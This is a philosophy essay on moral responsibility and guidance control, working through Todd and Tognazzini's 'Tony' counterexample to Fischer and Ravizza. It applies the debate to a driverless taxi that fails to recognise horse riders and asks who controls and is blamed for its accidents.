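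The researchers present these results as preliminary, and the drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community. They tested 15 predictions about how ratings would relate to behaviour and confirmed only the one about conflict and feeling understood, with a p-value of 0.001. If the 15 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 1.5 per cent of the time. The result for reaction times, with a p-value of 0.014, is weaker, since chance would produce at least one result that extreme about 19 per cent of the time.

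## What a gap in the pattern does to control and responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza accept that a regularly receptive agent will sometimes miss a reason. Todd and Tognazzini use this to build a counterexample, a man with a single gap in his receptivity. They argue that the theory gives a wrong result about him whether or not his pattern is understandable. The same difficulty arises for a taxi that recognises every kind of road user except one.

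### Tony's blind spot

Tony slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. The slap will hurt, which is a reason not to do it, but Tony cannot recognise that reason. He would not see your pain as a reason against slapping you in any possible situation where he acts from the same kind of mechanism. He does recognise this kind of reason with everyone else. For example, he sees Jessica's pain as a reason not to slap her, and Brian's as a reason not to slap him.

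Todd and Tognazzini gave Tony a motive that is not morally vile, because some readers would hold him responsible simply for acting on a vile one, even if he could not see the reasons against doing so.

Tony's mechanism seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. In at least one possible situation he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her, and that is all the reactivity they require. He also recognises many reasons, some of them moral, and misses only your pain. If a regular pattern can have exceptions, one gap should not disqualify him. The theory then implies that he has guidance control when he slaps you. Yet he could not have recognised the reason against it, so it seems unfair to blame him.

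Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's pattern is too odd to count as understandable. But they assess the mechanism behind an action, and Tony uses the same mechanism when he deals with Jessica. If that mechanism is not regularly receptive, he lacks guidance control with Jessica too. He would then not be responsible for slapping her, even if he fully recognised her pain as a reason not to.

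The theory therefore faces a dilemma:

- If Tony's pattern is understandable, he is responsible for slapping you, although he cannot see the reason not to.
- If his pattern is not understandable, he is not responsible for slapping Jessica, although he can see the reason not to.

By the third-party test, the second description fits Tony better. Todd and Tognazzini say that you are special to him "for some inexplicable reason", so a sane outsider who knew all his values and beliefs still could not make sense of the gap. A tired man who once overlooks your pain makes the sort of mistake that Fischer and Ravizza tolerate, but Tony would overlook it every time. Choosing between the descriptions does not remove the dilemma, though, because each leads to a result that Todd and Tognazzini reject.

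We would need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart before we could say that Tony uses a different one when he deals with you. Saying so would give results that look right. He would not be responsible for slapping you, because that mechanism recognises nothing, but he would be responsible for slapping Jessica, because his usual mechanism is in good order. Without a principled distinction, though, we could equally attribute the ticket buyer's failure at $6 million to a separate mechanism, and no pattern would ever count as broken.

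### Three repairs

Todd and Tognazzini think the theory is worth repairing. The simplest repair would be to extend its claim about reactivity to receptivity, so that a mechanism that can recognise one sufficient reason can recognise them all. On that view, Tony can see your pain as a reason but doesn't. Todd and Tognazzini object that critics already dislike the claim about reactivity, and that it is even less plausible about receptivity, since people surely can recognise some reasons and not others. The repair would also make the pattern requirement redundant. The ticket buyer can recognise that $5 million is too much, so she would automatically count as able to recognise that $6 million is too.

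A weaker claim is that a person who can recognise one reason of a given kind can recognise any reason of that kind, though she might be blind to other kinds entirely. Todd and Tognazzini find this claim attractive. They imagine a friend who breaks a promise to Jim and admits that the promise was a reason to act differently. He then breaks a promise to Jill and claims he cannot see how that promise was a reason. We would suspect him of being obstinate about Jill, or of having been mistaken or dishonest about Jim.

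But they can rebuild the counterexample using kinds of reasons, a point they credit to the philosopher Randolph Clarke. Suppose Tony cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason but recognises reasons of every other kind. He slaps someone when the only reason against it is that it will hurt. He could not have recognised that reason, yet his mechanism still looks regular because it misses only one kind among many.

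Todd and Tognazzini endorse a third repair, which adds a condition to the theory. Besides being regularly receptive in general, the mechanism must be receptive to the actual reason. It satisfies this condition if and only if there is a possible situation in which

1. the same mechanism operates,
2. the same sufficient reason to do otherwise is present, and
3. the agent recognises that reason.

Tony fails the condition when he slaps you and satisfies it when he slaps Jessica.

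Todd and Tognazzini do not object to this repair, but it deals with only half of the dilemma. An extra condition can only rule out responsibility, so if Tony's pattern is not understandable, he is still not responsible for slapping Jessica. The repair therefore works only if a mechanism with an inexplicable gap can be regularly receptive, and allowing this makes the pattern requirement much weaker.

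The condition is also too easy to meet. Suppose Tony would see your pain as a reason if you were wearing a green scarf, but not otherwise. He would meet the condition even if he slapped you when you weren't wearing one, because he only has to recognise the reason in one possible situation. We learn as little about Tony from that one odd situation as we did about the ticket buyer from one price.

According to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer was the first to see a version of their worry. Fischer's earlier work with Ravizza contains an idea close to the third repair. In 2000, they held that the mechanism of Fred, the agoraphobic, could have responded to his actual reason for leaving the house, his daughter's wedding. They inferred this from the claim that reactivity is all of a piece.

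Fischer came to treat that claim as dispensable in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006). Without it, Fred's ability to flee a fire would not show that he could have left the house for the wedding. The theory might then need to apply a condition about the actual reason to reactivity as well as to receptivity.

### A taxi that misses horse riders

Suppose the taxi company trained its model only on city streets. The taxi slows for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but the model labels a person on a horse as part of the roadside, like a hedge. The model is usually highly confident in this label, so the taxi steers round the rider without slowing or consulting the remote worker. One clear morning the taxi passes a rider at 40 mph, and her horse bolts and throws her.

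The company has also instructed its taxis to pass cyclists with only half a metre to spare, because this saves time. On another day, the same taxi correctly recognises a cyclist, passes him at half a metre and knocks him down.

If the taxi's pattern is understandable, the company seems to have had guidance control, through the taxi, over the rider's fall, even though the taxi could not recognise the reason to slow down. If the pattern is not understandable, the company had no such control over the fall or over the collision with the cyclist, even though the taxi recognised the cyclist and followed the company's instructions.

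Tony's blindness seems to excuse him because he is the person we would otherwise blame. With the taxi, we would blame people who know that horses bolt and who may have been able to find out that the taxi made no allowance for it, so the taxi's blindness does not excuse them in the same way.

The first repair is false of the taxi, because being able to recognise cyclists does not enable it to recognise riders. The second depends on how we divide reasons into kinds. If all road users belong to one kind, the taxi is a counterexample, because it recognises some of them and misses others. If riders are a separate kind, the second repair might be true, but it would not help, because the taxi would resemble the Tony who is blind to all pain.

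Even that narrower claim is doubtful. The example of Jim and Jill is persuasive because someone who sees why one promise matters understands something about promises in general. But the taxi's model sorts things by appearance, so it might learn to recognise riders on brown horses and still miss a rider on a grey one.

The third repair does better, but the taxi shows that one possible situation is not enough. Suppose the remote worker now identifies an unclear object, instead of saying only whether it is a school bus. After the accident, engineers simulate the encounter 100 times. They keep the software, the hand-off rule and the rider the same, but vary the light, the weather and the angle of approach. The table gives three possible results.

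| Result | Simulations in which the taxi recognises the rider | Receptive to the actual reason? |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | No, as far as the simulations show |
| B | 4, all in thick fog | Yes |
| C | 93 | Yes |

In result B, the fog makes the model uncertain enough to consult the worker, who recognises the horse. The taxi satisfies Todd and Tognazzini's condition, but on a clear morning it is no better at recognising the rider than in result A. In result C, the taxi can recognise the rider in most conditions, and the accident looks like an ordinary lapse.

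A better condition would apply the pattern requirement to the actual reason. The situations in which the mechanism would recognise that reason would have to make sense together with those in which it would not. Result B fails, because no concern for riders could explain why the taxi protects them only in fog. Result C passes if its seven misses make sense, for instance if low sun hides the horse in all of them. This condition must also allow some misses, because if it required the mechanism to recognise the reason every time, a single miss would mean that nobody had control.

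### Keeping the taxi away from horses

The company could leave the model as it is and narrow the conditions of use, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. For example, it could bar its taxis from every road within a mile of a riding school. This would protect riders because the taxis would seldom meet them. But the blind spot would remain, and a taxi that did meet a rider would still pass her at 40 mph.

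One could reply that the map of closed roads is now part of the mechanism. In that case, we need to know how the map would change if the facts did. If nobody updates it, the taxis will drive past a new riding school, and the larger system will respond to riders no better than the vehicle does. If staff look for new riding schools every week and close the roads near them, the system does respond to riders, but only roughly, because the closures cover places where riders are likely to be and miss a rider who is three miles from the nearest stable.

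Tony's case is similar. If his friends keep you out of his way, he still cannot recognise your pain. But if he learns about the problem and avoids you because he might hurt you, he is treating your pain as a reason to stay away. It is then hard to claim that he cannot recognise it, unless he is only following his friends' advice.

Changing where a system operates can also change which reasons it needs to recognise. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, how responsive a system must be depends on the context. They think a driverless car may be under meaningful human control even if it cannot comply at all with the laws of war or the norms of patient care. They would also expect a robot in healthcare to respond more to a user's distress than one in a shop.

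By this standard, a taxi that only moves around an underground car park may have no relevant blind spot about horses. A motorway is a harder case because, although the law may keep riders off it, a horse that escapes from a trailer still gives every driver a reason to slow down. The tracking condition concerns the reasons relevant in the circumstances, and there the horse is relevant even if it is rare.

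### Three verdicts on a broken pattern

It is hard to deny that the company controlled how the taxi passed the cyclist when the taxi recognised him and followed the company's instructions. But if we apply Fischer and Ravizza's definition to the whole mechanism, a system with a broken pattern would be outside human control altogether, because a mechanism that is not regularly receptive gives nobody guidance control over anything it produces.

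It is more plausible for the erratic taxi, whose misses share no pattern that anyone can find. A manager who sends that taxi out cannot tell in advance which buses it will stop for. Each stop is a response to a real bus, but from her point of view it is partly luck.

A second verdict is that the system is outside control only in the affected cases. This fits most people's intuitions about Tony, and it lets us say that the company controlled how the taxi passed the cyclist but not how it passed the rider. But this verdict requires somebody to know which cases are affected. The engineers may think their model misses only horse riders when it misses anyone whose head is unusually high above the road, including a child on her father's shoulders.

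Taken alone, this verdict would reward neglect. Each new blind spot would leave the company in control in fewer cases, and so responsible for fewer accidents. A company that never tested its taxis with horses could be better off than one that had fixed the problem.

A third verdict avoids this result. Control remains if a person knew of the gap and could have acted. Suppose an operations manager has read in a test report that the taxi does not slow down for riders. She could close the lane beside the stables, but she leaves it open because the detour takes four minutes. Although she cannot make the taxi recognise riders, she can keep it off the lane where it would meet them. She is responsible because she decided to leave the lane open, just as a drunk driver is responsible because he decided to drink.

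| Verdict | Taxi hits a cyclist it recognised | Taxi passes a rider, and nobody could have known of the gap | Taxi passes a rider, and the manager knew of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside control altogether | No control | No control | No control |
| Outside control only in affected cases | Control | No control | No control |
| Control survives if someone knew and could have acted | Control | No control | Control |

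The second and third verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. The taxi is not receptive to riders, so nobody can exercise control by relying on it to notice them, but the manager can still exercise control by keeping the taxi away from them. A description of the accident needs to include both facts.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further in a military case, where a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, in an unlawful attack that gives her side an advantage. They argue that the attack satisfies their tracing condition. They argue that it also satisfies their tracking condition, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. They would clearly hold her responsible.

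That seems right about the commander, but it credits the weapon with too much receptivity. If a system tracks reasons whenever it does what its user wants, a user can close any gap in its receptivity by not caring about the reasons it misses. The taxi would become receptive to all the reasons that matter as soon as the manager stopped worrying about riders. It makes more sense to say that the weapon is not receptive to the reasons against the attack, and that the commander is responsible because she knew this and exploited it.

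### Knowing about the gap and being able to act

Whether the third verdict applies depends on how knowledge is divided among people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits, but the commanders who accept responsibility for it overestimate what it can do. They find a responsibility gap in this case.

This is less strict than it can seem, because neither group has much reason to act, even though together they know everything they need to. The programmers expect the commanders to deal with the danger, and the commanders do not see any danger. At the taxi company, engineers who know that the model was never trained on horses may likewise leave the choice of roads to a manager who assumes that the taxi recognises everyone. An email from the engineers could be enough to close this gap, because the manager would then both know about the blind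 spot and be responsible for the roads.

The tracing condition requires only that someone understands the system or is "in the position to understand" it, so she could meet it without having read the email. She was arguably in that position if a clear warning about horses was in her inbox, but she was not if the engineers sent her forty pages of accuracy figures that never mentioned horses.

In the military case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven blame the commanders' mistake on too little training or experience. They also cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. She would need to know its range and accuracy, whether it could comply with humanitarian law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven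 doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it.

They argue that both users and designers have a duty to prevent such gaps. Users must check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. In one example, a pilot could have checked his cockpit systems before a flight but did not, and the systems then prevent him from avoiding a collision. He can be responsible for the collision because he skipped that check. But he must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what he knows, so if they failed in their duties, the responsibility may be theirs.

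Knowledge does not give someone control without some power to act on it. Suppose a junior tester discovers that the taxi misses riders. She understands what could happen and expects people to blame her if it does. She reports the problem, but her manager ignores her, and she has no authority to close roads or take taxis out of service. She seems to meet both clauses of the tracing condition, yet she does not control what the taxi does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend more than the two clauses state, because they also say that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. It would be better to include this requirement in the condition itself.

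### From control to blame

A person can be in control, and morally responsible, without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow when we judge someone morally responsible for wrong or bad behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza note that a person can also be morally responsible for something morally neutral. Their theory is meant to identify who is morally responsible. They leave the conditions for blameworthiness to a further theory, which they suggest could take account of which reasons an agent can recognise and act on. Fred's need for something as drastic as a fire, for example, helps explain their reluctance to blame him.

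The manager's case shows that a person can control a choice without necessarily being to blame for the harm that follows. Suppose that she knows about the blind spot and sends the taxi past the stables because a passenger is having a heart attack and the detour might kill him. She instructs the remote worker to watch the road, but the worker's screen freezes and the taxi frightens a horse. The manager has as much control over the choice of road as she would if she wanted to save four minutes, but she may deserve no blame, because she has a good reason for the risk and took precautions against it.

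Someone can also deserve blame for not knowing. Imagine two companies that run identical taxis in the countryside. One tests its taxi with horse riders in many conditions, but by bad luck the tests miss a fault that appears only with grey horses at dawn. The other does no tests with animals because they would delay the launch. Both taxis then fail to detect a rider on a grey horse at dawn, and neither company's managers know about the gap. But the second company's managers could easily have found out that rural roads have horses on them, and they chose not to look. The third verdict should therefore cover people who ought to have known about a gap as well as people who did.

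Blame can also increase while receptivity stays the same. If the company keeps the same taxi on the same lane after the first rider falls, it can no longer say that it did not know. The manager who left the taxi there is much more to blame when the second rider falls, even though the taxi detects no less than it did before.

### Judging a mechanism over time

Fischer and Ravizza test a mechanism by asking what it would do at one moment in a range of possible situations. Under a proposed replacement, the mechanism must actually respond to reasons often enough over a span of time. The test was changed because being able to do better in some other possible situation may not be enough to justify blaming or punishing someone in the actual one. If a woman has often responded to similar reasons before, we have better grounds for expecting her to respond now.

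This proposal is attractive for machines because they keep logs. An investigator could count how often the taxi responded to road users in the past year without having to imagine anything. But the count can hide a blind spot. If the taxi met 50,000 road users and recognised all but the 25 riders among them, it responded 99.95 per cent of the time. Tony's record could look just as good if he rarely met you.

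If the investigator counted each kind of road user separately, she would find that the taxi recognised none of the 25 horse riders it met. But to decide which kinds to count, she would probably have to rely on the possible situations that the proposal was supposed to replace. She would also have nothing to count if the company had kept its taxis away from horses. Fischer and Ravizza's test can still establish that such a taxi cannot recognise riders, because the test covers riders the taxi never meets.

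A record over time is more useful as evidence about a lapse. If the taxi recognised 990 of its last 1,000 riders, in all sorts of conditions, we have good reason to think it could have recognised the one it missed this morning. The log helps us answer the question about possible situations, but doesn't replace it.

### Correcting the model

Suppose that after the accident the engineers retrain the model on thousands of pictures of horses, and the taxi begins to slow down for people on horseback. The retraining either restores the old mechanism's regularity or replaces the mechanism, depending on how much the mechanism includes.

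If the mechanism is the process that steers the taxi on the road, retraining has probably replaced an important part of it, as Uber's software revision did after the Tempe crash. A two-year record can be used to judge a single mechanism only if that mechanism lasted the full two years, and combining the old model's misses with the new model's successes would give a figure that is accurate for neither model.

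If the mechanism also includes the company's way of finding and correcting mistakes, the retraining may be one of its normal responses. Suppose engineers review every log in which a taxi passes a person without slowing down, and retrain the model whenever they find a common cause. They would have corrected a blind spot about wheelchair users in the same way. This larger mechanism was receptive to riders all along, but it responded too slowly to help the one who fell. But if the company retrained the model only because a newspaper printed a photograph of the injured rider, the retraining is poor evidence of such a mechanism.

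The correction also has to restore recognition of riders in general, including those on other roads and other horses. If the engineers teach the model to recognise only one brown horse on one lane, the taxi will respond correctly when it repeats that journey, but its pattern of responses will make no more sense than before.

Even a successful correction can leave the company with less control for a while. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Mary, who strongly supports the right to abortion until a surgeon secretly gives her the opposite values. Her new values come with a mechanism that responds to reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza say she is not at first responsible for acting on it. She may become responsible later, for instance if she finds out about the surgery and accepts the result.

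The engineers retrained their own model, so nobody has manipulated the company as the surgeon manipulated Mary. But they may not know what the new model can do. Perhaps it now recognises riders but misses some cyclists the old model would have recognised. The manager knew she had to keep the old taxi away from stables, but she does not know where the new one is unsafe. The engineers should therefore repeat the tests on every kind of road user and tell her what they find before she reopens the lane.
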